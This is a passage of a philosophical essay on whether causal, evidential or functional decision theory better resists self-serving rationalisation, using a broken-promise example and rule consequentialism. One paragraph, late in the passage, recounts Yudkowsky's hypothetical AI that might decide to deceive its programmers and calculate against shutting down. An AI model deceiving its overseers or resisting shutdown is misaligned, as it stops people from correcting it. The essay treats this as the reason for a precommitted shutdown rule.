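Causal decision theorists answer, as they do about inflation, that the woman should bind herself beforehand if she can. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that followers of CDT and EDT would both do so gladly. But they object that binding oneself takes foresight and often money, and argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to pay, it should also be rational simply to pay. In *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, Bermúdez explains the names decision theorists give these two approaches. A sophisticated chooser removes the tempting option in advance, as Nora would if she took charge of the van keys. A resolute chooser leaves the option open and sticks to her plan anyway. Bermúdez thinks the basic questions about resolute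 choice are whether it is rational and how anyone manages it.

### Acting as if everyone had known

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has a practical version that requires no theory of functions. In *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), he weighs the consequences of each act in the ordinary way, except that he pretends that picking an act causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who picks it. If he is thinking of breaking a promise, he includes what he would have lost if the other person had known all along that he would break it. This loss is often large, because he usually made the promise in order to be believed. If he is thinking of passing on a secret, he includes the loss of never having heard it.

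A few years earlier, Christiano (2013) had proposed a more abstract version in *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism*. This theory recommends whichever act would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. Nobody would confide in followers of a theory that recommended betraying confidences, so the theory recommends keeping them.

The concert came out $6 ahead in Nora's sums once she had raised her estimate of her friend's chance of finding a driver to 95%. Under Christiano's test, her friend would have known when she offered to help that she would drop him for a concert. He would have thanked her and booked someone else, and he might have stopped thinking of her as someone to ask. That loss doesn't depend on whether he can find another driver, and avoiding it is surely worth more than $6 to her. She can still tell herself that he wouldn't have minded, but he would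 know best, and she could ask him.

Christiano defends pretending that his decision can change what somebody already believed about him, and counting the resulting loss, because he thinks the pretence is close to the truth. People form expectations about him from their past dealings with him, his reputation, their experience of similar people, his face and manner, and their reasoning about what he would probably do. His decision affects some of these directly and is correlated with others. He also doubts that secrecy makes much difference. If someone catches him cheating when he was unlikely to be caught, they will think much worse of him than if he had cheated in plain view. For example, a 50% chance of losing $200 worth of trust and a 5% chance of losing $2,000 worth both have an expected cost of $100.

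Most of these are ordinary causal effects, and Christiano accepts that only some of his reasons depend on rejecting CDT. A follower of CDT could therefore adopt most of his practice, so FDT's advantage is smaller than it appears in the desert case.

His most useful protection against excuses is arguably his separate promise not to use complicated reasoning to explain why letting someone down is consistent with integrity. He believes that if he did that reasoning properly, he would conclude that he should be roughly as straightforward as he has promised to be. Other people may want more than that. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, a forum essay, points out that we find it easier to trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect her reputation.

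### Loyalty to a past self

Some people who find FDT's advice attractive no longer claim that rationality requires paying at the cash machine. They recast FDT as a theory about commitment, in which a person makes a single general commitment, as early as she can, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed herself to. If she later finds herself in the city owing $1,000, she pays out of something like loyalty to her earlier self, who needed the lift.

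This lets her avoid some strange claims, such as that paying affects the past or that she is really a mathematical function. She does have to be able to keep such a commitment, but people keep smaller ones, such as getting up early only because they decided to the night before.

The general commitment has a serious weakness as a guard against rationalisation, though, because nobody has written out its terms. Nora's actual promise had a date, a task and a witness. But on Thursday evening, with a concert ticket in front of her, she has to work out what she *would have* committed to, and she may well conclude that she would have allowed an exception for rare chances.

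The philosopher Johanna Thoma raises a similar problem for attempts to defend self-control by judging strategies instead of acts. As Bermúdez summarises her argument, a tempted person will usually prefer a strategy that permits selected exceptions to one that permits none, so the temptation reappears in the choice of strategy. A defender of FDT can reply that Nora should choose her strategy as if her friend had not yet decided whether to rely on her. Judged that way, a strategy with exceptions looks worse, provided that he would have noticed the exceptions.

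### One lapse as evidence

A follower of EDT has a different reason to worry about making a single exception, because she treats giving in today as evidence that she will give in on similar occasions in the future.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie made this idea central to his account of willpower, and Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, turned it into an economic model. They assume that people don't know exactly how strong their own will is and can't accurately recall how strong a past temptation felt. They therefore judge themselves by what they did. Someone who breaks her diet concludes that she will probably break it again, and then sees less point in trying. Fear of that conclusion helps her to resist. In the simplest version, a weak-willed person holds out if

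c/β − (B − b) ≤ δ × λ × ΔV

Here *c* is the discomfort of resisting, and β is her strength of will, a number below 1. The lower β is, the more the discomfort counts. B and *b* are the later benefits of holding out and of giving in. On the other side, ΔV is the value to her of facing the next occasion still believing in herself, δ discounts that value because it lies in the future, and λ is the chance that she will remember a lapse.

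Suppose, with invented figures, that *c* is 4, β is 0.5 and B − b is 6. The discomfort feels like 8, so today's benefits fall short by 2 and she would give in if she thought only about today. If ΔV is 3, δ is 0.9 and she is certain to remember, the right-hand side is 2.7, which is more than 2, so she holds out. If she has only an even chance of remembering, it falls to 1.35 and she gives in. This may explain Ainslie's report that patients who record their impulsive behaviour tend to behave impulsively less often.

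Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001) as support. For each subject, the experimenters looked for two sums such that the subject would take the smaller one today over the larger one in six days, but would wait for the larger one if both were delayed by another ten days. They then offered subjects the smaller sum now or the larger one in six days, and told them that they would face the same choice four more times and could choose differently each time. A third of the subjects switched to waiting. When the experimenters added that the present choice was the best indication of the later ones, 46% switched, though with so few subjects the difference could be due to chance. The result shows that thinking of a choice as one of a series helps some people to be patient. However, the subjects were resisting impatience and did not need to justify themselves to anyone.

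Even a weak version of this thought would be enough for Nora. Suppose she expects to make ten similar promises over the next few years, and each one she breaks would cost her $100. If going to the concert makes her think she is more than 0.6 percentage points likelier to break each promise, the expected cost exceeds the $6 by which the concert was ahead.

The model's results are less encouraging for rules that allow exceptions. Bénabou and Tirole let the difficulty of resisting vary, so that on some days even a strong-willed person would be right to give in. If she can later tell those days from the others, and starts out with enough confidence in herself, she can keep a flexible rule that allows for genuine hardship. If she can always find an excuse she can't check later, the flexible rule breaks down. She then gives in on easy days, holds out on days when she shouldn't, or does some of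 both. Bénabou and Tirole think that misers, workaholics and people with anorexia may be so afraid of looking weak to themselves that they can't allow an exception even when it would do them good. So personal rules also work better when someone can check the excuses, and defenders of causal and economic frameworks have been arguing for such checks.

Treating lapses as evidence can also give someone who has already broken her rule an excuse to stop trying, because she may conclude that she is hopeless. Bénabou and Tirole cite psychologists who warn that under zero-tolerance rules, a minor slip often leads to a complete collapse.

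It is also doubtful how much this favours EDT over CDT. In the model, remembering today's lapse discourages the person from trying tomorrow. This is an ordinary causal effect, so a follower of CDT who understands her own psychology would count it too. EDT adds something only when the act reveals a weakness that would have led to the later lapses anyway, and that case resembles the smoking lesion. Keeping the promise would then be a good sign about Nora's character, but it would not make her any more reliable.

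### "Agents exactly like me, today"

Bénabou and Tirole mention that Ainslie traced his idea back to Immanuel Kant, who held that a person should act only on principles that she could want to become universal laws. Elizabeth Anscombe objected in 1958 that this test is useless until someone specifies which descriptions of an act are relevant. A person who wants to lie can't easily will that everyone should lie whenever it is convenient, but she could happily will that everyone in exactly her position should lie.

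The same trick seems to work on policies. "Keep every promise, except when this band plays on this Saturday" is a valid policy. Since Nora is the only agent exactly like her today, she can sincerely say that she would want all such agents to follow it.

A defender of FDT has a better reply to this than Kant did. Kant's test lets the person applying it choose the description, whereas in FDT the relevant cases are the ones that actually depend on the agent's decision function. The hitchhiker in the desert gains nothing by adopting the policy "pay every driver except the one who picks me up today", because the driver is predicting exactly that case and will see that the hitchhiker won't pay. The hitchhiker loses the lift however narrowly she describes her exception.

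The reply is weaker in Nora's case. Her friend never thought about this band or this Saturday. He thought, roughly, that Nora was reliable, and he might have thought so even if her function had returned "concert" on one very unusual input. If so, someone who applied FDT honestly could conclude that she may go. If his impression did depend on what she would do in such cases, she should help him. Nora has to decide which is true, and philosophers dispute whether "the same function" even has a definite meaning. FDT therefore guards best against special pleading when somebody predicts the agent in fine detail, which friends seldom do.

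Christiano's test is similarly unclear about what counts as "the kind of person who picks that option". In *Taking integrity literally*, Hoffman asked him about someone hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. If everyone knew what kind of person would do that, the neighbours would know that they were living next to a dissident. Christiano answered that they would learn only that this person *would* act subversively if her views differed drastically from theirs. Hoffman replied that under the Nazis even this was not safe to let people believe. On Christiano's test, how bad the consequences of hiding the family are depends on how one describes the kind of person who does it.

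Hoffman also worries about who counts as "everyone". If integrity means caring what other people would think of one's character, a sufficiently violent gang can put pressure on any principle by treating it as a sign of disloyalty. Someone could also exploit this definition by picking an audience that would approve of what she wants to do. Nora, for example, could pick her fellow fans, who might think well of someone who never misses a show.

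She could close much of this gap by letting the person she might wrong choose the description. Her friend would probably choose "someone who let me down on moving day" over "an agent who attends one exceptional concert". This is sensible advice, but it isn't part of FDT, and a follower of CDT or EDT could take it just as easily.

### What a policy can cost

William MacAskill (2019) presents a more dramatic case against FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor, who makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. The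 agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice won't affect anybody's trust in her.

Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. A follower of FDT reasons that if her function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, so there would have been no bomb. As a policy, taking Right costs about $100 for certain, while taking Left carries one chance in a trillion trillion of a horrible death. She therefore takes Left and burns, unless avoiding that death is worth more to her than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must recommend the best outcome to a person who is certain of the outcomes, and FDT does not.

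Abram Demski, who considers himself a follower of FDT, replied to MacAskill that the theory should be judged by the odds in the problem as a whole. An agent who takes Left will almost never meet the bomb. Complaining about the one time she does is like calling a bet foolish because it lost, when the odds of winning were a trillion trillion to one. Another commenter pointed out that much depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the agent who sees a bomb knows that she is in a different situation, and policy-based theories also allow her to take Right.

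Demski's reply is consistent, but it may not persuade someone who is looking at a bomb. A more practical answer, also from the comments, is that the agent has probably been misinformed about the predictor. In real life, the chance that somebody wrote a false note is far greater than one in a trillion trillion. If the predictor's record is not what it seems, the argument for Left no longer holds. This answer is sensible, but it also gives Nora a possible rationalisation, because she could decide that her friend was never really relying on her.

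The case for choosing policies matters for rationalisation because visible harm is one ground on which outsiders can object to a bad decision. A person who judges policies can admit that her act will do terrible damage and still defend it by the good the policy would have done in situations that never arose. If she already wanted to do the damage, that defence would be convenient for her, and an outsider would have trouble testing it.

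MacAskill suggests keeping CDT and using it to judge characters as well as acts. Defecting against one's twin may then be the right act, but it is still right to be the sort of person who cooperates, since other people can often tell what someone is like and may offer her opportunities because of it. He would treat the hitchhiker in the same way. This captures much of what is attractive about FDT without its verdict in the bomb case. But the hitchhiker at the cash machine still has the same excuse for not paying as a government that failed to bind itself has for breaking its word, and a follower of FDT doesn't have that excuse.

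### Choosing a theory for its verdicts

People can also rationalise when they choose which decision theory to believe. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) worries that people often start with a verdict about what to do and use it to justify a view about how to make decisions. He imagines a friend who plays an unfamiliar dice game because playing feels right, and infers from that feeling that the winning outcomes must be more likely. The friend should instead have used the odds to decide whether to play.

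DiGiovanni calls a strong feeling about what to choose in a given case a verdict-level intuition, and argues that it is not itself a reason. To say "I should choose A" is to claim that there are decisive reasons for A, so any justification has to come from those reasons. The intuition may help someone find them, but they must be convincing on their own.

DiGiovanni thinks that many supporters of FDT have worked backwards from their certainty that a person should cooperate with her psychological twin, even though she can't influence what the twin does. FDT supports this verdict if the decision-maker is an algorithm running in both of them. DiGiovanni replies that he seems to be just a human. There may be good independent arguments for thinking of people as algorithms, but wanting a particular verdict is not one of them, because a person should form a view of what a decision-maker is before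 judging what it should do.

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that their argument relies on results, since followers of FDT get more of what they want. DiGiovanni and MacAskill both doubt that this does much to settle the debate. The theories disagree about what counts as doing better, so causal decision theorists can dismiss their poor results in Newcomb's problem.

The criticism also applies to CDT and EDT. One common reason for preferring CDT to EDT is that it permits smoking in the smoking lesion problem, and DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Rachael Briggs writing that CDT "yields the right answer" there. He also quotes writers who favour EDT in particular cases for similar reasons. He shares the intuition in favour of smoking, and he traces it to the principle that decisions are not about arranging to receive good news. But he feels equally sure about cooperating with the twin, which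 looks very much like arranging to receive good news. Anyone who adopts CDT because it says to smoke, or EDT because it says to take one box, has fitted a theory to a verdict, just as the supporter of FDT has.

Many philosophers would defend the practice. They adjust general principles and judgments about cases until the two agree, and they let each support the other. A strong intuition might also reflect good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni replies that people have had very little feedback on whether their intuitions are reliable here, but he would change his mind if well-designed studies showed that they were.

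That dispute is still open, but Nora's case does not depend on it. Philosophers who think about imaginary twins usually have nothing to gain from the answer, but Nora wants to go to a concert, so her feeling that it would be all right to go is poor evidence for any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a person could do better than either CDT or EDT by choosing well when to follow each, and they count this against both theories. Nora could switch for worse reasons, reasoning causally when she wants to break a promise and about policies when she wants someone else to keep one. If she took DiGiovanni's advice, she would have to settle what kind of decision-maker she is before anyone offered her a ticket.

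## The case for fixed rules over any calculation

People who hold the third view would tell Nora to stop looking for the right theory. They argue that anyone clever enough to use CDT, EDT or FDT is also clever enough to rationalise with it, and that Nora will be most inventive when someone offers her a ticket. They think she needs a rule that no argument can override at that moment, and some also think it matters which temptations she lets near her.

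### Arguments that could justify anything

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a test for styles of thinking in his essay *Galaxy Brain Resistance* (November 2025). "Galaxy brain" is internet slang for reasoning so elaborate that it reaches an absurd conclusion. The test is how hard it is to abuse a style of thinking to argue for something one has already decided on for other reasons. Buterin compares this to falsifiability in science, since an argument that could justify anything gives no support to any particular conclusion.

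One of Buterin's examples is the argument that "it will happen anyway". Some people building AI to automate the whole economy say that others would do it if they stopped. Buterin answers that this assumes someone else is always ready to take their place, which is much less true where a handful of companies make most of the progress. One company's decision can also influence others, and it usually has more options than carrying on or shutting down. Even without these replies, the argument would be suspect, because a looter could use it to justify taking the last television from a shop window.

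Another example is "I can do more from inside". Someone works for an organisation she thinks is doing harm, and tells herself she is a moderating influence. She can say this whatever she does there, and her salary and colleagues give her motives to believe it. She could make the claim easier to test by writing down on her first day what she expects to change and by when.

Both examples are awkward for defenders of CDT, because both are causal arguments. Someone following CDT should ask "What difference would it make if I didn't?", and Nora was answering that question when she told herself that her friend could always hire a driver. An outsider can check her answer by ringing some drivers, but it is much harder to check what a whole industry would have done without one company.

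Neither of Buterin's two remedies is a better calculation. One is to have principles, meaning firm rules about what one won't do, however good the argument for doing it. The other is to "hold the right bags", crypto slang for owning the right assets. He means that people should avoid money and social circles that would reward them for believing the wrong thing. He recommends that people worried about AI not work for a company that is speeding up the most capable autonomous systems, and not live in the San Francisco Bay Area.

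### Distrusting a convenient conclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of this argument in 2008, nine years before he and Soares published *Functional Decision Theory*. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that people evolved a tendency to believe sincerely that they should seize power for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, a person's sense that their own power grab is righteous is weak evidence that it would help anyone else.

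In *Ethical Injunctions*, he turns this into rules against doing certain things even when they seem right. His example is never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because it is far more likely that you have made a mistake than that the murder is justified. He doesn't deny that there could be exceptions, but like winning lottery tickets, they can't be identified beforehand, so their existence doesn't justify breaking the rule.

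Suppose that on 1,000 occasions people consider doing something seriously harmful for a greater good, and that the act would be justified on 10 of them. Suppose also that people judge correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the act is justified.

| | They conclude it is justified | They conclude it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Justified (10 occasions) | 9 | 1 |
| Not justified (990 occasions) | 99 | 891 |

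They conclude 108 times that the act is justified, and they are right 9 times, or about 8% of the time. The conclusion is some evidence, since it raises the chance that the act is justified from 1% to about 8%, but the act is still probably wrong. If wanting to do it leads them to approve half of the unjustified acts instead of a tenth, they reach the conclusion 504 times and are right less than 2% of the time, so it is almost no evidence that the act is justified.

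One of Buterin's remedies, avoiding bad incentives, makes the conclusion more reliable by moving people from the second set of numbers back towards the first. Another, a firm rule, stops them from acting on the conclusion, so it helps even when the conclusion is unreliable.

The argument's weak point is the figure of 10 in 1,000. Yudkowsky supports his claim with an evolutionary story and his own experience of people making excuses, but he has no count of how often such conclusions are mistaken. Few people would dispute that murder and bank robbery are rarely justified. But smaller wrongs, such as missing a friend's moving day, may be justified fairly often, in which case the same arithmetic gives much less reason for distrust.

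### Correcting for one's own mistakes

Someone who accepts all this might try to include it in her calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for doing so. They were interested in scientific reports on possible catastrophes, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. When a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is really the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. The overall chance is

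P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Here X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A that it is flawed. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The overall chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

People make many mistakes even when they don't want a particular answer. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of the statistical results were flawed. They also note that an argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate, because its model doesn't fit the case, or because someone miscalculated. Recomputing the result catches only the third kind of failure.

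The formula matters most when the original probability is tiny, but it can also matter when a decision is close, as Nora's is. Raising her friend's chance of finding a driver from 80% to 95% lowered his chance of finding nobody from 20% to 5%. Going to the concert is the better choice only if that chance is below 6.25%. Let *q* be the probability that she changed the figure because she wanted to go, and that 20% was right. His chance of finding nobody is then 5% × (1 − *q*) + 20% × *q*, which exceeds 6.25% when *q* is more than one in twelve. So she should go only if she is at least 92% sure that she had good reasons for changing the number.

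But Nora also has to supply *q*, and she can persuade herself that it is small. Yudkowsky anticipates the suggestion that people should redo the calculation to allow for their own bias, and replies, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?"

Suppose people look again at the 108 acts they approved in the table. If they still want to do them, they might approve all 9 of the justified ones again and 90% of the others, so the chance that an approved act is justified rises only from 8% to 9%. If a stranger with no stake checks the 108 acts instead, and is right 90% of the time, 45% of the acts that pass are justified. Ord and colleagues similarly point out that a second argument reduces the risk of error if it is independent of the first. This supports the defenders of economic frameworks, who want outsiders to check the working, more than it supports people who want to do without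 calculation.

### High prices and binding rules

The arithmetic also doesn't rule anything out absolutely. If a conclusion is right one time in twelve, acting on it still has positive expected value whenever the benefit of being right is more than eleven times the harm of being wrong. Someone determined to act can therefore justify it by claiming an enormous benefit, such as saving the country or protecting all future generations.

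Yudkowsky's injunctions are meant to stop her from getting that far. He imagines an unfinished AI with a rule to shut itself down if it ever decides it should deceive its programmers. That decision would probably mean the programmers had made a mistake in its goals, and an AI with the wrong goals would probably calculate that it shouldn't shut down. So the shutdown has to happen without another calculation. He also warns against acts that usually turn out well but occasionally end in disaster for reasons the person deciding never thought of. Having gotten away with such acts before is poor evidence that they are safe.

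Yudkowsky isn't willing to make the rules absolute for people, though. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry, the *Hydro*, to sink a cargo of heavy water that Germany wanted for its nuclear research. A watchman found them. Haukelid told him they were hiding from the Gestapo, and the watchman agreed to say nothing. Haukelid thought about warning him but decided it might endanger the mission, so he thanked him and shook his hand. The ferry sank and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, yet he says he can't criticise what Haukelid did.

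This is a serious concession, because the *Hydro* closely resembles his own example of a murder that nobody should commit. If the rule allows an exception here, someone has to decide which other cases are similar, and a person with a motive will be tempted to decide that hers is. He does give one useful warning sign, which is that the people he has seen arguing their way out of ethical rules always wanted more lenient ones. An outsider could look for this without knowing a person's motives.

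### Reading, ranking and choosing the rules

Few people reject rules outright, as the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried did. More often, they keep the rule and reinterpret it. A shoplifter may agree that stealing is wrong but argue that the shop got its goods by exploiting people and so never rightfully owned them. Nora could pay for a van driver and say that this counts as the help she promised. Her friend could easily tell her whether it does, but only if she asks him before Saturday.

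Rules also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives a sample list that includes both keeping promises and paying special attention to the needs of family and friends. If Nora's sister goes into hospital on Friday night, Nora can't follow both. She could rank the rules in advance, but she can't foresee every clash, and she must use her own judgment when the ranking doesn't cover one.

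Someone has to choose the rules. If Nora chooses them, she may pick the ones she would find easy to keep. If she adopts the rules of the people around her, she also adopts their mistakes. In many times and places, someone who never let an argument override the rules she grew up with would have returned an escaped slave to his owner.

Even good rules prevent some worthwhile acts. In the table, people who refuse to act on any of their 108 conclusions avoid 99 unjustified harms but lose 9 acts that would have been worth doing. Yudkowsky accepts that strictness is right only because of the direction in which people are biased. He imagines creatures that overestimate how much they harm others when they help themselves. They would need the opposite rule, or they would be afraid to breathe in case they used up someone else's oxygen. Some people, including the misers and workaholics in Bénabou and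 Tirole's account of personal rules, are closer to those creatures than to Nora.

### Calculating once, in advance

Rule utilitarians have an answer to some of these objections. They choose rules by calculating which ones would do the most good, and then follow the rules without calculating. The philosopher George Berkeley argued in 1712 that people should frame moral rules by looking to the good of mankind, but should look only to the rules when they act.

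This helps against rationalisation because of its timing. If Nora chooses her rule in January, she doesn't know whether she will next be the person with a concert ticket or the person with a flat full of boxes, so she has less reason to favour either. She can also take as long as she likes to choose. Being able to revise the rule next January partly answers the complaint about conservatism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives bias as one reason not to calculate case by case. Another is that people who knew everyone else was biased and calculating might expect others to break promises or steal whenever they could convince themselves it was for the best. Philosophers disagree about whether trust would collapse in such a society.

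Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, describes critics' standard objection as a dilemma. If rule utilitarians add an exception for every case where breaking a rule would do more good, they end up with "do whatever does the most good", and Nora has to go back to calculating. If they don't, they seem inconsistent, since doing good was the point of having the rule.

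In his encyclopedia entry, the philosopher Brad Hooker gives a reason not to keep adding exceptions to a moral code. People have to learn the code, and complicated codes are harder to teach. In his example, a simple code would be worth *n* once people accepted it, and a more demanding one would be worth *n* + 5. Subtracting the burden of getting people to accept each code, 1 for the simple code and 7 for the other, leaves *n* − 1 and *n* − 2, so the simple code is better. Nora's clause about rare chances and people who can cope would also have to do enough good to outweigh the burden of teaching it. It probably wouldn't, because nobody could teach it without also teaching people how to abuse it.

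The effort of teaching rules doesn't fully answer the charge of inconsistency. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* cites the complaint that it is "rather arbitrary" to choose rules for the good they do and then refuse to judge acts the same way. This is a real problem for a theory of what makes acts right, but less of one for a safeguard, because someone who merely thinks that breaking the rule would do more good is in the position the table describes. Many utilitarians avoid the problem by using rules only to make decisions. But Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that this can be awkward too, since they may tell people to follow a rule and then call the resulting act wrong.

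### What is left to decide on Saturday

Keeping a fixed rule differs from following FDT, though choosing a rule in January and keeping it in June looks a lot like choosing a policy. A follower of FDT works out the best policy when she needs it, and has to judge at that point whose expectations depend on her decision function. With her fixed rule, Nora only has to check whether she promised.

The two views also rest on different reasons. LessWrong's *Ethical Injunction* describes a man who confesses to a priest that he is planning a murder. He confesses only because he expects the priest not to testify, so a priest who would testify wouldn't hear the confession. This argument is about policies and would apply even to a priest with perfect judgment. The argument from corrupted hardware, by contrast, would apply to Nora even if nobody had predicted what she would do. Yudkowsky doesn't extend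 his ban on letting ends justify means to a society of AIs that estimate accurately, whereas he and Soares offer FDT as a theory for any rational agent.

A follower of CDT can value a rule too, but only for its effects, such as making people trust her or building a good habit. On Saturday she asks what breaking it once would cause, and if her friend will forgive her and the habit will survive, she has no reason left to keep it. According to a wiki summary that the forum user MinibearRex reposted, Yudkowsky asked in his next post, *Prices or Bindings?*, whether an ethical rule is a strong consideration that others can outweigh or is binding. For a follower of CDT it can only be a consideration to weigh, unless she has physically removed the other option. A commenter on the repost didn't want every promise to carry the clause "unless my future self decides the promise is stupid", because promises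 would then be worth very little. If Nora had offered her friend a promise with that clause, he would presumably have booked a driver.

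## How much each theory leaves to the user's judgment

Nora has to supply some of the figures and classifications herself, whichever theory she follows. A small game shows what she has to supply under each theory and how much it matters.

Suppose Tom has promised to help with the same move and has a ticket for the same concert. He and Nora can't reach each other before Saturday, so each has to decide alone. If both help, the work is light and each gets a payoff of 3. If both skip, the move falls through, neither enjoys the concert much, and each gets 1. If only one skips, that person gets 4, and the other, left to move all the furniture, gets 0.

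Whatever Tom does, skipping is worth exactly 1 more to Nora than helping (4 instead of 3 if he helps, 1 instead of 0 if he doesn't). She has a reason to help only if her helping goes along with a much better chance that he helps too. Let *a* be the chance that Tom helps if she helps, and *b* the chance that he helps if she skips. Her expected payoffs are:

- for helping: 3a
- for skipping: 4b + 1 × (1 − b) = 3b + 1

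So she should help if *a* − *b* is more than 1/3. Followers of all three theories can make this comparison, but they disagree about what may count towards the gap between *a* and *b*.

A follower of CDT counts only the effect of her act on Tom, which is nil, so the gap is zero and she skips. A follower of EDT counts everything she can infer about Tom from her act. If *p* is the chance that their choices match, whichever choice she makes, then helping is worth 3*p* and skipping is worth 4 − 3*p*, so she helps if *p* is above 2/3. A follower of FDT counts only the matching that comes from Tom computing the same function as she does. Let *q* be the chance that he does. His choice then matches hers, and otherwise it stays the same whatever she chooses, so the gap is *q* and she helps if *q* is above 1/3.

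Now suppose that anyone who skips will pretend to be ill, and loses 10 if the friend who is moving finds out. If the chance of discovery is *d*, a follower of CDT expects to gain 1 − 10*d* by skipping, so she helps if *d* is above 10%. Followers of EDT and FDT also have to estimate *d*.

| | What Nora must estimate | Helps if there is no penalty | Helps if *d* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | *d* | never | no, only if *d* is above 10% |
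| EDT | *d* and *p* | if *p* is above 67% | if *p* is above 58% |
| FDT | *d* and *q* | if *q* is above 33% | if *q* is above 17% |

CDT needs only one estimate here, fewer than the other theories, and an outsider can partly check it. Nora could ask twenty people who have faked an illness whether they got caught. If two did, the rate is 10%, which is exactly where her answer changes, so she could get the answer she wants by choosing how to count one doubtful case. People who got away with it may also prefer not to admit it. She can check *p* by counting how often she and Tom have made the same choice.

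She could not find *q* by counting matches, because different values of *q* can produce the same match rate. Suppose that she and people like Tom match 80% of the time. If 60% of those people compute her function and the rest match her half the time by luck, *q* is 0.6 and a follower of FDT helps. If only 30% compute her function and the rest match her 71% of the time because they had similar upbringings, *q* is 0.3 and a follower of FDT skips.

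On this evidence, CDT looks the hardest to rationalise with. But if there is no penalty, Nora doesn't need to rationalise, because CDT already recommends skipping, which is what she wants to do. A theory with few free inputs protects other people from her excuses only when, applied honestly, it recommends something she doesn't want to do.

### When two people compute the same function

To estimate *q*, Nora has to assume that there is a fact about whether Tom computes the same function. MacAskill doubts this. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If someone types 2 + 2, the foreign one displays −4. If the minus sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there use the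 sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the machines themselves determines which interpretation is right. He argues that, in the same way, whether a follower of FDT should take one box or two depends on how we interpret what the predictor's simulation is doing.

He adds that, on most accounts of physical computation, a single process runs many algorithms at once, because its physical states can be matched to the steps of a computation in many ways. If part of the US economy happened to match Nora's decision function, supposing that she chose differently would also mean supposing that the economy was different.

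Without anything so exotic, Nora can make *q* sound high by truthfully describing Tom as someone who also weighs promises against treats, or low by truthfully describing him as someone who does whatever his wife suggests.

She can do something similar with the friend who trusted her. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor isn't running anyone's decision function, so on the most natural reading a follower of FDT treats the prediction as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. Levinstein and Soares (2020), who defend FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, accept the same verdict for a predictor who goes by eye colour. But they hold that a prediction does depend on people's decisions when it comes from an appointment book that reliably records where those people will be, because the book's contents depend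 on what they decide.

FDT needs a boundary somewhere between the eye colour and the book. MacAskill asks the reader to imagine a long series of cases in which a simple physical trait gradually turns into a sophisticated predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one. Nora's friend probably falls in the middle of such a series. If he trusted her only because she is a nurse and nurses are usually reliable, his trust doesn't depend on her decision function, and FDT gives her much less reason to honour it. He may not know whether that was why he trusted her.

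### Supposing something impossible

Even if everyone agreed about who computes what, a follower of FDT would have to imagine her function returning something other than what it actually returns. For example, a function that squares numbers returns 49 for 7, so supposing that it returned 50 means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, doubts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that anyone knows how to do this.

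Mathematicians sometimes reason from impossible suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and draw conclusions until they reach a contradiction. By that standard, Schwarz points out, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. For example, if FDT had recommended taking two boxes when it actually recommends taking one, the opaque box would be empty and would also hold a million dollars.

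He also argues that the agent's probabilities would violate ordinary probability theory, which requires a person who is certain of some premises to be certain of whatever they entail. Someone who supposes that 7 squared is 50 is presumably still certain of the basic rules of arithmetic, which entail that it is 49. This matters because FDT's formula multiplies and adds probabilities.

Schwarz's remaining worry is the most relevant to excuses. When Nora supposes that her function returned "concert" for this Saturday, FDT as it stands doesn't specify whether she should also suppose that it would return "concert" for next month's promise, so she has to decide. Her friend's trust in her probably survives if only this Saturday's output changes, but if the output changes for every promise she makes, nobody would have trusted her to begin with.

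Schwarz describes a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, but who believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have been born. He is very glad to exist, so he concludes that he should have children. His conclusion depends on the assumption that his father faced the same choice and reasoned in the same way, which he is free to believe or doubt as he likes.

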